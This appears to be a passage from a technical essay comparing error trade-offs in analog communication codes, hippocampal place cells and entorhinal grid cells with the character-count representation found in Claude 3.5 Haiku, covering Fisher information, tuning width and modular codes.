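The table suggests that the designer needs to know the noise in advance, and Ziv (1970), in *The behavior of analog communication systems*, proved a general version of this. For any practical scheme, the mean squared error falls no faster than 1/S² as the signal power S grows. The ideal error falls faster than this when more than two channel values are available for each source value. Ziv concludes that no single scheme can be ideal at every power if the channel's bandwidth exceeds the rate of the source. For a smooth curve, the error falls only as 1/S.

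Later researchers looked for curves that come close to the ideal at one chosen noise level. Vaishampayan and Costa (2003), in *Curves on a sphere, shift-map dynamics, and error control*, generated such curves with the equation ṡ = As, where A is a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is −A). Such a matrix produces a steady rotation, so these curves are the bounded screw lines of the previous section. They found that a code's performance depends on the length of the curve and the minimum distance between its folds. Codes whose frequencies grow exponentially, each a fixed multiple of the one before, were among those that performed well.

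Adding a third pair to the two-frequency example shows why that works. A pair at frequency 64, with all three pairs shrunk to keep the vector's length at 1, makes the curve another 6.5 times longer. The distance between the nearest folds falls only from 0.54 to 0.44, because the pair at frequency 8 separates the new folds just as the pair at frequency 1 separated the old ones. The brain may use the same kind of code, since grid cells represent an animal's position at several periods.

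A code can also escape the limit on smooth curves by giving up smoothness. Taherzadeh and Khandani assign the binary digits of x to the n coordinates in rotation. They then read each coordinate's digits in a base slightly larger than 2, which leaves gaps between the values that a coordinate can take. More noise corrupts more of the later digits but leaves the early ones intact. A single code of this kind can come arbitrarily close to the ideal rate as the noise shrinks. However, it performs worse in strong noise, and its points form a fractal set instead of a curve.

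*Analog Error-Correcting Codes Based on Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Wornell, 1998) presents a code for channels with unknown or changing noise. The code repeatedly applies the tent map, which stretches an interval and folds it in half. According to Taherzadeh and Khandani, its performance collapses below some signal-to-noise ratio, as happens with the other codes built from dynamical systems.

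Other designs divide the range of x among several curves. Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013), in *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, placed a set of curves on a sphere. Buvarp and Werner allocated the range according to how densely each curve's tube fills the space and how reliably the receiver can identify which curve the signal is on. In their simulations in four and six dimensions, codes with two or three candidate curves beat a single curve at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. Using several curves adds another kind of far error, because the receiver can mistake one curve for another.

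### From a radio receiver to a network

Transformers also limit the length of their vectors, through normalisation, so they face the same conflict between stretching a curve and keeping its folds apart. But the precision results from communication theory assume a receiver that searches the whole curve for the nearest point, which a linear readout can't do. For the code with frequencies 1 and 8, the best weighted sum of the four coordinates predicts x with an R² of 0.62, even without noise. The plain circle gets 0.61, so making the curve 5.7 times longer barely helps a linear probe.

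By the same calculation, a closed curve with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 has an R² of at most 0.83 if the counts are spread evenly around it. Gurnee and colleagues measured 0.985 for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Haiku's curve must have a component that advances steadily over most of the range. Engineers have no reason to include such a component in a communication code.

Attention heads are closer to the engineer's receiver. In Merhav's analysis, if the candidate vectors have equal length, the receiver's probabilities are a softmax over the inner products of those vectors with the received signal. An attention head also applies a softmax to inner products, but the match is exact only if the head multiplies them by 1/σ². The head learns its multiplier in training, and its candidates are limited to values that occur at earlier tokens. Neural networks can also learn to decode in other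 ways. Buvarp and Werner train them to recover the position along each curve.

A learned decoder may compare its input with slightly wrong vectors. Merhav calculates the effect of this mismatch. If the cosine similarity between the right vector and the one used is ρ, the critical value of ln K is multiplied by ρ². When ρ = 0.9, this lowers it by 19%, as would 11% more noise.

The noise model is harder to carry over from communication theory to neural networks. An engineer can measure σ and treat the noise as independent of the message. In a residual stream, much of the noise in the count comes from other features, which may push the activation in particular directions and depend on the text. A network can also miscount before it encodes the count. This moves the point along the curve to the vector for the wrong count. Stretching the curve doesn't reduce this error, so a longer curve would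 help little if miscounting causes most of the five-character error of Haiku's probes.

Miscounting also makes the engineer's best codes unattractive. With frequencies 1, 8 and 64 spread over 150 counts, the fastest pair turns by 154° at each step, and neighbouring counts have a cosine similarity of only 0.35. A miscount of one character would therefore lose most of the signal, much as it would with separate axes.

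A high rebound in the similarity matrix means that another fold of the curve is nearby, so ringing shows how close a curve is to making far errors. The code with frequencies 1 and 8 rebounds to 0.86, while the rank-5 curve derived earlier rebounds only to 0.17, which puts its folds 1.29 apart. With noise of 0.2 per coordinate, the rank-5 curve would have a local error of about 3.5 counts and would jump to the far side of the circle roughly once in 1,500 readings. Haiku's secondary bands are faint, so if its noise is similar to the engineer's, local errors should be far more common than jumps between folds.

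## Place cells, tuning width and Fisher information

Local and far errors also occur in populations of neurons. Neuroscientists have studied the balance between the two in populations where each neuron responds to a limited range of a variable. A well-known example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in one part of its environment.

John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky published the first recordings of place cells in 1971. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes how O'Keefe recorded from the hippocampus of rodents as they foraged freely for scattered food. As *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space* explains, a camera tracks a rat while electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of a neuron. The rat's positions at each spike form a cluster, which is the cell's place field. Dividing the number of spikes in each stretch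 of floor by the time the rat spent there gives the cell's tuning curve.

On a narrow track, the animal's position is a single number. *Comparing Mouse and Rat Hippocampal Place Cell Activities and Firing Sequences* gives typical field lengths of 40 cm in rats and 33 cm in mice on the same track, with peak rates of 9.0 and 6.9 spikes per second. *Differences in reward biased spatial representations in the lateral septum and hippocampus* gives an average of 29 cm, counting only fields of at least 15 cm. Fields can be much larger at the ventral end of the hippocampus, where they reach about 10 metres according to *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning*.

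In the comparison of species, 12% of the rat cells and 36% of the mouse cells had more than one field. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, found that place cells have multiple fields in a 1.8 by 1.4 metre box. The calculations below assume one field per cell.

### Overlapping fields trace a curve

As an animal walks along a track, the average activity of N neurons traces a curve in a space with one axis per neuron. The point on the curve for position x is (f₁(x), …, f_N(x)), where fᵢ(x) is the average number of spikes that neuron i fires in a fixed time window when the animal is at x. Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020) call this curve the coding line in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*.

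The overlap of the fields determines the similarity matrix. If the tuning curves are identical Gaussian bumps of width σ, spaced evenly and closely, the cosine similarity between two positions a distance d apart is

exp(−d²/4σ²)

With σ = 10 cm, a field is about 40 cm long if we put its edges where the rate drops to 14% of the peak. The similarity is 0.78 at a distance of 10 cm, 0.37 at 20 cm and 0.02 at 40 cm. The similarity matrix has a bright diagonal and no stripes. Firing rates can't be negative, so the inner product of two lists of firing rates can't be negative either.

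Subtracting the average vector makes some similarities negative but doesn't produce ringing. On a circular track 2 metres around, the similarity falls to about −0.21 by a distance of 50 cm and then stays nearly flat. For a population of overlapping bumps like this, the similarity rebounds only if we also reduce the number of dimensions. If we keep only the two slowest Fourier pairs, it falls to −0.52 at about 60 cm and recovers to −0.15 on the far side of the track.

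### Fisher information is the squared speed of the curve

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the observed responses changes with the encoded value. If p(r|x) is the probability of the spike counts r = (r₁, …, r_N) at position x, it is

J(x) = the average over r of (d/dx log p(r|x))²

The Cramér–Rao bound states that an unbiased estimate of x, meaning one that is correct on average, has a variance of at least 1/J(x).

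The usual model of a neuron's noise is a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. If the neurons vary independently, the log probability is

log p(r|x) = the sum over i of (rᵢ log fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x) − log rᵢ!)

and its derivative is the sum of (rᵢ − fᵢ) fᵢ′/fᵢ. The average of (rᵢ − fᵢ)² is the variance fᵢ, and the cross terms average to zero because the neurons are independent. This leaves

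J(x) = the sum over i of fᵢ′(x)²/fᵢ(x)

The curve moves at the rate fᵢ′ along axis i, and the noise on that axis has a standard deviation of √fᵢ. Dividing each rate by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them gives the same sum. Fisher information is therefore the square of the curve's speed when distance along each axis is measured in standard deviations of the noise.

For Gaussian tuning curves the sum simplifies. If the whole population fires S spikes on average in the time window, then

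J = S/σ²

Each spike gives the animal's position with a standard error of σ, and averaging S spikes reduces the error to σ/√S. Suppose 100 cells cover the 2-metre track with σ = 10 cm and a peak rate of 9 spikes per second. In a tenth of a second, the cells together fire 11.3 spikes on average, so the bound on the error is 3.0 cm, much smaller than the width of any one field.

### Narrower tuning helps for one variable

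Narrowing the tuning curves has two effects. Each spike becomes more informative, in proportion to 1/σ², but fewer cells respond at any position. If the encoded variable has D dimensions, the number of responding cells is proportional to σᴰ, so

J ∝ σᴰ⁻²

For one variable, halving the tuning width doubles the Fisher information. For two variables, the width makes no difference, and for three or more, broader tuning is better. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived this rule for tuning curves of any shape, many kinds of noise and some correlation between neurons. Under this rule, narrow place fields are better on a track, but field size makes no difference on an open floor.

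The rule assumes that the encoded variables have unlimited range. Brown and Bäcker (2006) limited the range in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* and found that narrow tuning improved accuracy for two variables as well as one, while an intermediate width was best for three or more. Tuning width can also differ between variables. *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons* shows that a population encodes one feature most accurately when its neurons are tuned narrowly to that feature and broadly to all the others, which keeps many neurons active.

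Zhang and Sejnowski's rule also ties the width of a tuning curve to the steepness of its sides, because it stretches or shrinks the whole curve. In his thesis, Bethge (2003), in *Codes and Goals of Neuronal Representations*, separated the two by studying flat-topped tuning curves. If w is the width and s is the distance over which the response falls from its maximum to zero, then

J ∝ wᴰ⁻¹/s

For one variable, only the steepness of the tuning curves matters, and narrow tuning appears better because a narrow bump has steeper sides. Bethge also showed that two neurons can make Fisher information arbitrarily large if their tuning curves can have any shape. Such a code would be useless in practice, because its curve winds so tightly that slight noise would cause one value to be mistaken for a distant one.

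### When there are too few spikes

Fisher information depends only on the slopes of the tuning curves at one value, so it measures local errors but not large ones. In a population of place cells, a large error can occur even without a nearby fold in the curve. If no cell fires during the time window, the response is at the origin, and the position could be anywhere.

The table applies this to the 100 cells on the circular track, with a 0.1-second window. The calculation assumes that cells never fire outside their fields and that the decoder guesses when there are no spikes. Typical error is the root-mean-square error.

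| Tuning width σ | Average number of spikes | Error from Fisher information | Chance of no spikes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 22.6 | 4.2 cm | 1 in 6 billion | 4.3 cm |
| 10 cm | 11.3 | 3.0 cm | 1 in 79,000 | 3.1 cm |
| 7.5 cm | 8.5 | 2.6 cm | 0.02% | 2.9 cm |
| 5 cm | 5.6 | 2.1 cm | 0.4% | 4.2 cm |
| 2 cm | 2.3 | 1.3 cm | 10% | 19 cm |

The best tuning width is about 7.5 cm. At a width of 2 cm, Fisher information underestimates the error by a factor of 14. A width of 7.5 cm corresponds to a field 30 cm long, which is close to the measured sizes of place fields, but the match means little because the best width depends on the number of cells and the time window chosen for the example. If the window is one second, the cells fire ten times as many spikes and the best width drops to about 1.2 cm.

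Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik (2002), in *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding*, had already shown that the best Gaussian tuning width depends on the decoding time. They found that Fisher information is a valid measure of precision only if each neuron's expected spike count can vary over a large enough range. Short decoding times matter in practice. Berens, Ecker and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited*, cite evidence that animals can make perceptual decisions in less than 100 milliseconds, when many cortical neurons have fired at most a few spikes.

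Berens and colleagues simulated 100 neurons tuned to the orientation of a stimulus, with time windows from 10 to 1,000 milliseconds. Broad tuning was better for short windows and narrow tuning for long ones. They also calculated how often an ideal observer would confuse two orientations. At the tuning width that maximises Fisher information, only three neurons respond to each orientation, however large the population is. To tell two very different orientations apart, the observer has to work out which group of three is responding, despite background firing. Adding neurons doesn't help, so the observer still makes errors in a task that should be easy.

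A larger population can still gain precision quickly if its tuning curves don't narrow too fast. Based on Fisher information alone, the width should shrink like 1/N and the mean squared error like 1/N². Kim and colleagues added the chance of silence to the calculation and found that the best width shrinks like (log N)/N, which gives a mean squared error proportional to (log N)/N². Their simulations of 64 to 2,048 neurons agreed with this.

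They found the same trade-off in simulated networks that hold a value in memory as a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. Narrowing the bump made it drift more slowly, but a bump that was too narrow sometimes collapsed and re-formed far away on the ring.

### Noise that neurons share

Neurons don't vary independently. If the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance matrix C at every value, the Fisher information is

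J = f′ᵀ C⁻¹ f′

where f′ is the direction in which the curve is moving. Noise is most harmful when it points along the curve, because it then looks like a change in the encoded value.

The effect of correlated noise depends on which neurons fluctuate together. If all neurons fluctuate up and down together, the bump of activity changes height but stays in place. If only neurons with similar tuning fluctuate together, one side of the bump can rise while the other falls, which looks like a shift. In simulations by Berens and colleagues, correlations shared by all neurons improved the code compared with independent noise, while correlations limited to similarly tuned neurons made it worse. *The Effect of Noise Correlations in Populations of Diversely Tuned Neurons* (Ecker, Berens and colleagues, 2011) also describes these limited correlations as highly detrimental when all tuning curves have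 the same shape.

Fisher information can also be misleading about the effect of correlations. Berens and colleagues compared correlations that strengthen with firing rate to uniform correlations. The rate-dependent correlations gave higher Fisher information at every window length, but an ideal observer did better with them only for windows longer than 100 to 200 milliseconds. For windows shorter than 50 to 100 milliseconds, the observer did worse with them than with independent noise.

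### More neurons for common values

So far, all the tuning curves have had the same width. In *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014) worked out how best to allocate a fixed number of neurons and spikes when some values occur more often than others. They assume that neighbouring tuning curves overlap by the same amount everywhere, so the curves are narrower where they are packed more densely. With density d(x) and peak rate g(x), the Fisher information is approximately proportional to d(x)²g(x).

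They then maximise a lower bound on the information that the responses carry about x, which amounts to maximising the average of log(d²g) over the distribution p(x) of values. An extra neuron near x raises this average by an amount proportional to p(x)/d(x). At the optimum this ratio must be the same everywhere, since otherwise moving a neuron could raise the average. The best density d(x) is therefore proportional to p(x), and the best peak rate is the same for all neurons. The smallest difference an observer can detect is then proportional to 1/p(x).

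This is one possible explanation of dilation. Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items, such as five dots on a screen, and neurons that prefer larger numbers have broader tuning curves. Behaviour follows a similar pattern. According to Weber's law, the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size, so someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 can just tell 20 from about 24. If the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, the optimal tuning widths and the smallest detectable differences are both proportional to n. The neurons' preferred numbers are then evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

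The same argument predicts dilation for character counts. High counts can't be more common than low ones, because every line that reaches 100 characters has passed 40. In the test texts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which repeat the same prose at every line width, a count of 40 occurs about three times as often as a count of 100. If the model had learned from text with that mix of widths, the optimal tuning curves would be about three times as wide at 100 as at 40. Weber's law would make them 2.5 times as wide. The model learned from other text, so testing either prediction would require knowing the line widths in its training data.

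Uncertainty could also cause dilation. *Bayesian Integration of Information in Hippocampal Place Cells* proposes that place fields are larger where the animal is less certain of its position, which on a track is near the middle, far from the ends. Growing uncertainty about the count could broaden Haiku's average tuning curves in the same way, even if all counts were equally common.

A trained network's tuning curves can be placed differently from what Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory predicts. In the networks studied in *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities*, the peaks were densest on either side of the most common value. The paper suggests that the networks put the steep sides of the curves where stimuli were most frequent. This fits the formula for Fisher information, since a neuron contributes no Fisher information at the peak of its tuning curve,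 where the slope is zero.

### Irregular tuning curves

A population can encode a quantity with fewer neurons if their tuning curves are irregular instead of single bumps. *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons* (Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues, 2022) models a large first layer of neurons with Gaussian tuning curves of width σ, connected to a much smaller second layer. Each second-layer neuron sums many of these bumps with random positive and negative weights, which makes its tuning curve irregular. As the encoded quantity varies, the second layer's joint activity traces a curve that is long and tangled when σ is small, and shorter and smoother as σ grows.

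If R is the variance of each second-layer neuron's signal, η² the variance of its noise and N the number of such neurons, the mean squared error is approximately

2σ²η²/(RN) + (c/(σ√(2πN))) × (1 + R/2η²)^(−N/2)

where c is a constant that depends on the range of the variable. The first term comes from local errors and shrinks as σ gets smaller. The second comes from far errors and grows as σ gets smaller, because a longer curve has more segments that could come close to one another.

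When the signal variance is twice the noise variance, every two extra neurons roughly halve the far-error term. If σ is re-optimised for each N, every three extra neurons roughly halve the total error. If σ is held fixed, far errors eventually disappear and the remaining error falls only in proportion to 1/N. The error rises faster when σ is too small than when it is too large, so it's safer to choose a larger σ.

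This code is compressed, like Haiku's, but without the same ringing. The cosine similarity between two distant values is random, with a typical size of 1/√N, or 0.2 for 25 neurons. The signs follow no regular pattern, so the similarity matrix has no stripes.

Blanco Malerba and colleagues also fitted their model to recordings from monkey motor cortex, where many cells have complex tuning curves, and concluded that these neurons may use a compressed code of this kind. Their results show that a code can be accurate without finely arranged tuning curves, so an accurate code in a network isn't evidence that the network's curve has an optimal shape.

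### How far learned features resemble place cells

The ten character-count features that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku resemble place cells. Each feature responds to a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap so that two or three features are active at a time. A feature's activity, like a firing rate, can't be negative. Two distant counts have no active features in common, so the similarity between their lists of ten activities is zero and there is no ringing.

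The ringing comes from the decoders, the directions along which the features write to the residual stream. With activities aᵢ and decoders dᵢ, the inner product of the vectors for two counts b and c is

the sum over i and j of aᵢ(b) aⱼ(c) (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Separate neurons have perpendicular axes by construction, so for place cells only the terms with i = j remain. Haiku's ten decoder vectors are not perpendicular, so the vectors for distant counts can have positive or negative similarity. Place cells are therefore a good comparison for the features' activities, but a poor one for the vectors that later layers take as input.

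Place cells also have a kind of noise that language models lack. A place cell can fire a different number of spikes each time the animal visits the same spot, so counting spikes for longer gives a better estimate of the animal's position. A language model computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so the results about short time windows don't carry over. The formula with the covariance matrix C may still apply if C describes how the activations for tokens with the same count scatter around their mean. Measuring that scatter in Haiku would show how much of it lies along the curve, where it would be mistaken for a different count.

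## Grid cells: position coded at several periods

A place cell usually fires in one part of an enclosure, whereas a grid cell fires in many parts, at regular intervals. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) described grid cells in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Each cell fires whenever the rat is near any corner of an imaginary lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor. Neighbouring cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different phases, meaning that the lattices are shifted relative to each other. The lattices persist when landmarks are absent, which suggests that the cells help the animal keep track of its position from its own movements.

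*The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (Stensola, Stensola and colleagues, 2012) reports recordings from 968 grid cells in 15 rats. In each animal, the grid spacings clustered around a few values. One rat had peaks at 38.8, 48.4, 65.0 and 98.4 cm. The cells in a cluster, called a module, also share an orientation, and modules can respond independently when the shape of the environment changes. No rat had more than four or five detectable modules, but the electrodes covered at most half the length of the entorhinal area, so the paper extrapolates to a total in the upper single digits.

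In that rat, the ratios of each spacing to the next smaller one are 1.25, 1.34 and 1.51. Across animals, the ratio averages 1.42. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* reports that other recordings give averages of up to 1.7, and that individual ratios range from 1.2 to 2.0.

### Position as a set of remainders

On a line, a module with period λ gives the position x only up to a multiple of λ. Its phase is the remainder

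φ = x mod λ

As x increases, the phase goes round a circle once per period, so several modules together trace a curve made of circles.

The capacity of such a code is easiest to see when the periods are whole numbers. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* models a module of period λ as λ cells, one for each phase, with exactly one active at any position. Three modules with periods 7, 8 and 9 have 24 cells in total. Two positions give the same three phases only if their difference is a multiple of 7, 8 and 9. The smallest such difference is 504, because the periods share no factors, so the 24 cells distinguish 504 positions.

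The drawback is that a small error in one phase can cause a large error in position. The table shows what happens at position 42 if one module's phase is one step too high.

| Module with the error | Phases for periods 7, 8 and 9 | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 6 | 42 |
| Period 7 | 1, 2, 6 | 330 |
| Period 8 | 0, 3, 6 | 483 |
| Period 9 | 0, 2, 7 | 322 |

Each wrong answer differs from 42 by a multiple of the other two periods' product, so the smallest possible jump is 56 positions. These far errors resemble the jumps between folds of a communication code.

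Updating the position is easy. When the animal moves four steps, each module adds 4 to its phase and wraps around at its own period. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) gives the example of 97 + 4 with periods 7, 6 and 5. The phases of 97 are (6, 1, 2), and adding 4 to each gives (3, 5, 1), the phases of 101. All the brain's modules can update in parallel from the same movement signal, because no module needs information from another, whereas decimal addition needs a carry from one digit to the next.

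### Why the range grows exponentially

Adding a module with period 11 to the example takes 11 more cells and multiplies the range by 11, to 5,544 positions. In general, N modules whose periods are all close to λ and have no common factors use about Nλ cells to distinguish about λᴺ positions. A code with one cell per position would need about λᴺ cells.

Real periods aren't whole numbers, and noise blurs the phases, which can greatly shorten the range. Fiete and colleagues consider periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm. The exact phases first repeat after 2,356.2 cm. But at 108 cm the phases are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 cm, so a decoder that measures each phase only to within 1 cm can't distinguish that position from the starting point.

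To estimate the range with blurred phases, suppose the uncertainty is a fixed fraction δ of each period. Each module then has about 1/δ distinguishable phases, and N modules have (1/δ)ᴺ combinations. If the curve visited every combination before returning, in steps of about λδ, the range would be

λ(1/δ)ᴺ⁻¹

This is an upper bound, and the actual range is much shorter. Fiete and colleagues computed the first near-return numerically and found that with δ = 1/5, the range grows roughly as (1/δ) to the power 0.62(N − 1). Each extra module therefore multiplies the range by about 2.7 instead of 5. Most of this gap arises because a phase counts as returned if it is within δ on either side, so the chance of an accidental match in one more module is 2δ, or 0.4. That would multiply the range by 2.5 per module, close to the fitted 2.7.

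With 12 modules, periods from 30 to 74 cm and δ = 1/5, the grid code has a range of about 2 km and a resolution of 6 cm. Fiete and colleagues estimate that rats forage over distances of 100 metres to 1 km. Assuming 5,000 cells per module and the same capacity along both axes of the floor, they calculate that about 50,000 grid cells could cover a square 2 km wide. An idealised place code would need about ten billion cells to cover the same area.

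### Using spare range to correct errors

An animal whose range is smaller than the code can represent can use the spare capacity to detect errors. Fiete and colleagues illustrate this with periods 15, 17, 19 and 22, which distinguish 106,590 positions (they give 62,985, which is correct if 22 is replaced by 13). If the animal stays between 0 and 250, any two modules can locate it, because the smallest product of two periods is 255.

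Suppose the animal is at 200, with phases (5, 13, 10, 2), and the module with period 17 wrongly gives 14. A decoder can leave out each module in turn and find the position that fits the other three:

- without period 15, the position is 5,216
- without period 19, it is 1,850
- without period 22, it is 1,340
- without period 17, it is 200

Only the last answer lies in the permitted range, so the decoder recovers the true position without knowing in advance which module failed. This works for any single faulty phase because any two permitted positions differ in at least three of the four phases.

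Neurons are more likely to introduce small errors into every phase than a large error into one. In this example, positions 19 apart differ by only 4, 2, 0 and 3 steps in the four phases, so even errors of up to two steps in each phase can leave the decoder unable to choose between them.

Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) analysed how accurately an ideal observer could estimate position from noisy grid cells when the range of positions is much shorter than the maximum the code can represent. They found the code far more robust to noise than known sensory and motor population codes, and showed that a simple neural network can correct the errors. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) explains the geometry. In a space with one axis per module, the positions form parallel line segments, because all the phases advance together until one wraps around. Using only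 part of the range leaves fewer segments, and with suitable periods they can lie further apart. Noise perpendicular to the segments causes no error as long as the point stays closest to its own segment.

Noise along a segment, by contrast, shifts all the phases consistently and produces a valid code for a neighbouring position. If the rat misjudges how far it has walked, no decoder can detect the error from the grid cells alone.

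### The nested reading

In the code described so far, the periods can be similar and the range can be many times the largest period. Alternatively, the largest period can cover the whole range, with each smaller period refining the estimate from the larger ones. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015) illustrates this nested code with an animal that needs to know its position on an 8-metre track to the nearest metre. A place code needs eight cells for this, while a nested code needs only six, in three pairs. Each pair encodes one binary digit of the position. The first pair distinguishes the two halves of the track, the second the two quarters within each half, and the third the two metres within each quarter.

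Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*, choose each period from the error of the module above it. Let J be the Fisher information of a module with period 1. A module with period λₖ then has an error of about λₖ/√J, and the next period must be larger than this:

λₖ₊₁ = Cλₖ/√J

The safety factor C allows for errors larger than the typical one. Each module improves the precision by a factor of √J/C, so for a fixed number of cells per module, precision grows exponentially with the number of modules. In simulations with C = 20, the error matched the prediction. With C = 1, Fisher information predicted an even smaller error, but adding finer modules did not improve precision because the first module often indicated the wrong cycle of the second.

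The best ratio of periods under this rule is √J/C, so it varies with J and C. For 100 independent cells that each fire an average of one spike at their peak, with fields whose standard deviation is about 16% of the period, √J is about 29. The ratio is then 2.9 for C = 10 and 1.4 for C = 20. With 1,000 cells and C = 10, it rises to 9.

### The cheapest ratio

Wei and colleagues get a definite number by asking which ratio uses the fewest cells. Their simplest decoder looks only at the most active cell in each module, so it locates the animal to within one firing field. The calculation for a line takes four steps:

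1. To avoid ambiguity, a module's fields must be no wider than the next smaller period.
2. Making the fields exactly that wide uses the fewest cells. A module then needs a number of cells proportional to the ratio r between successive periods.
3. Dividing the range into R distinguishable parts takes ln R/ln r modules, so the total number of cells is proportional to r ln R/ln r.
4. This is smallest when ln r = 1, which gives r = e, or about 2.72.

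In two dimensions, the number of cells per module and the improvement in resolution are both proportional to r², so the same calculation gives r² = e, or r ≈ 1.65. The triangular lattice needs the fewest cells, for the same reason that it packs the most circles into a plane.

A decoder that pools the activity of all the cells needs a smaller ratio, because the extra peaks of a fine module can overlap the tails of the estimate from the coarser modules.

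| Decoder | Best ratio on a line | Best ratio on a floor | Floor ratios that need at most 5% more cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active cell only | 2.72 | 1.65 | 1.43 to 1.96 |
| All cells pooled | 2.3 | 1.44 | 1.28 to 1.66 |

Wei and colleagues compared the predicted ratios with two sets of recordings. The 24 ratios from Stensola's rats average 1.42, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and an earlier set of six averages 1.64. Each average is close to one of the predictions, but this is a weak test because any ratio from 1.28 to 1.96 is nearly optimal under at least one of the two decoders. That is nearly the whole range that experimenters have measured. It is more informative that the average ratio stays about the same from one pair of modules to the next, as the theory predicts. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* describes a continuing controversy over whether an efficient grid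 code needs precisely tuned periods.

The geometric progression of periods fits the nested reading but doesn't exclude the other. Wei and colleagues calculated that a grid with their optimal ratio can also cover distances beyond its largest period if each module has more cells. Animals might use this extra range to correct errors.

Removing individual modules would distinguish a nested code from one with similar periods, at least if place cells sum their grid-cell inputs. In a nested code, removing the small-period modules should widen place fields, and removing the large-period ones should add fields elsewhere. In a code with similar periods, removing any module should add fields at many scales. Lesions so far have removed small and large periods together. Place cells can also form without grid cells, which makes the results harder to interpret.

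### Grids without a search for the best code

A triangular grid can also arise without optimising range or precision. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs using non-negative principal component analysis* (Dordek, Soudry and colleagues, 2016) models grid cells as a layer that learns the principal components of place-cell activity. If the similarity between two positions depends only on their distance, these components are waves, as in the circular toy model. On a floor, waves of the same frequency in different directions have equal eigenvalues, so ordinary PCA doesn't settle how to combine them. The components formed square lattices when the model's weights could take either sign, and triangular ones when negative weights were forbidden. In the triangular case, the periods of the first two modules differed by a factor of about 1.4, which is as close to the recorded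 average as the predictions from efficient coding.

Researchers disagree more sharply about trained networks. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) extended the PCA argument to networks that learn to convert an animal's movements into place-cell activity. These networks developed triangular grids, but the researchers had chosen the target activity, giving each place cell an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround.

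In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained many networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids, and whether they did depended heavily on the shape of the training targets. They concluded that such grids reflect the researchers' choices more than the demands of navigation. Sorscher and colleagues replied that grids appear exactly when their own theory predicts them.

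The two positions are compatible on the main point, because if the targets' statistics determine the grids, other targets won't produce them. Learning to navigate is therefore not enough to explain the grids. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several modules without hand-chosen place-cell targets, but they trained the networks on a loss that was also chosen by hand, to directly reward properties of a good position code.

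### How a grid code differs from a slowly rippling curve

Both kinds of code consist of circles but differ in their frequencies. The table compares three codes for 504 positions. Each code has three Fourier pairs of equal size, so six coordinates. The slow curve makes 1, 2 and 3 turns over the range. The nested code makes 1, 8 and 64 turns, a ratio of 8, which is much larger than the brain's but easy to calculate with. The third code has the periods 7, 8 and 9 from the earlier example. The last column gives the R² of the best linear readout of position.

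| Code | Similarity of neighbours | Highest similarity after the first dip | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 turns | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 1, 8 and 64 turns | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Periods 7, 8 and 9 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.0005 |

With periods 7, 8 and 9, the code for position 42 is more similar to the code for 266 than to the code for 43. Fiete and colleagues found a comparable pattern in their 12-module model. As the distance between two positions grows, the similarity of their codes falls steadily for about the first 18 cm, then rises and falls irregularly. They point out that a linear readout therefore can't compute large distances.

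Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve is much closer to the slow curve, since its secondary bands are faint and a linear probe recovers the count accurately. In these tests the model handles counts only up to about 150, so it would gain little from a range that grows exponentially. A code with short periods would distinguish neighbouring counts more sharply, but a later layer would have to combine several phases nonlinearly to tell a short line from a long one.

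## Ramping cells and time cells as codes for elapsed time

Place cells and grid cells both represent position along strongly bent curves. Brains represent elapsed time with both a nearly straight code and a curved one. The nearly straight code comes from ramping cells, which gradually raise or lower their firing rates as time passes, so a cell's rate indicates how long ago something happened. In the curved code, each time cell fires only around one moment, and a population of them fires in sequence, much as place cells do when an animal walks along a track.

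Pastalkova and colleagues (2008) and MacDonald and colleagues (2011) published early reports of such sequences in the rodent hippocampus. According to *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network*, rats in MacDonald's task saw an object, waited ten seconds and then received an odour, and different neurons fired at successive times during the wait. When the delay was longer, some of these cells fell silent or fired at other times, and cells that had been silent began to fire. *An event map of memory space in the hippocampus* compares this change to the remapping of place cells.

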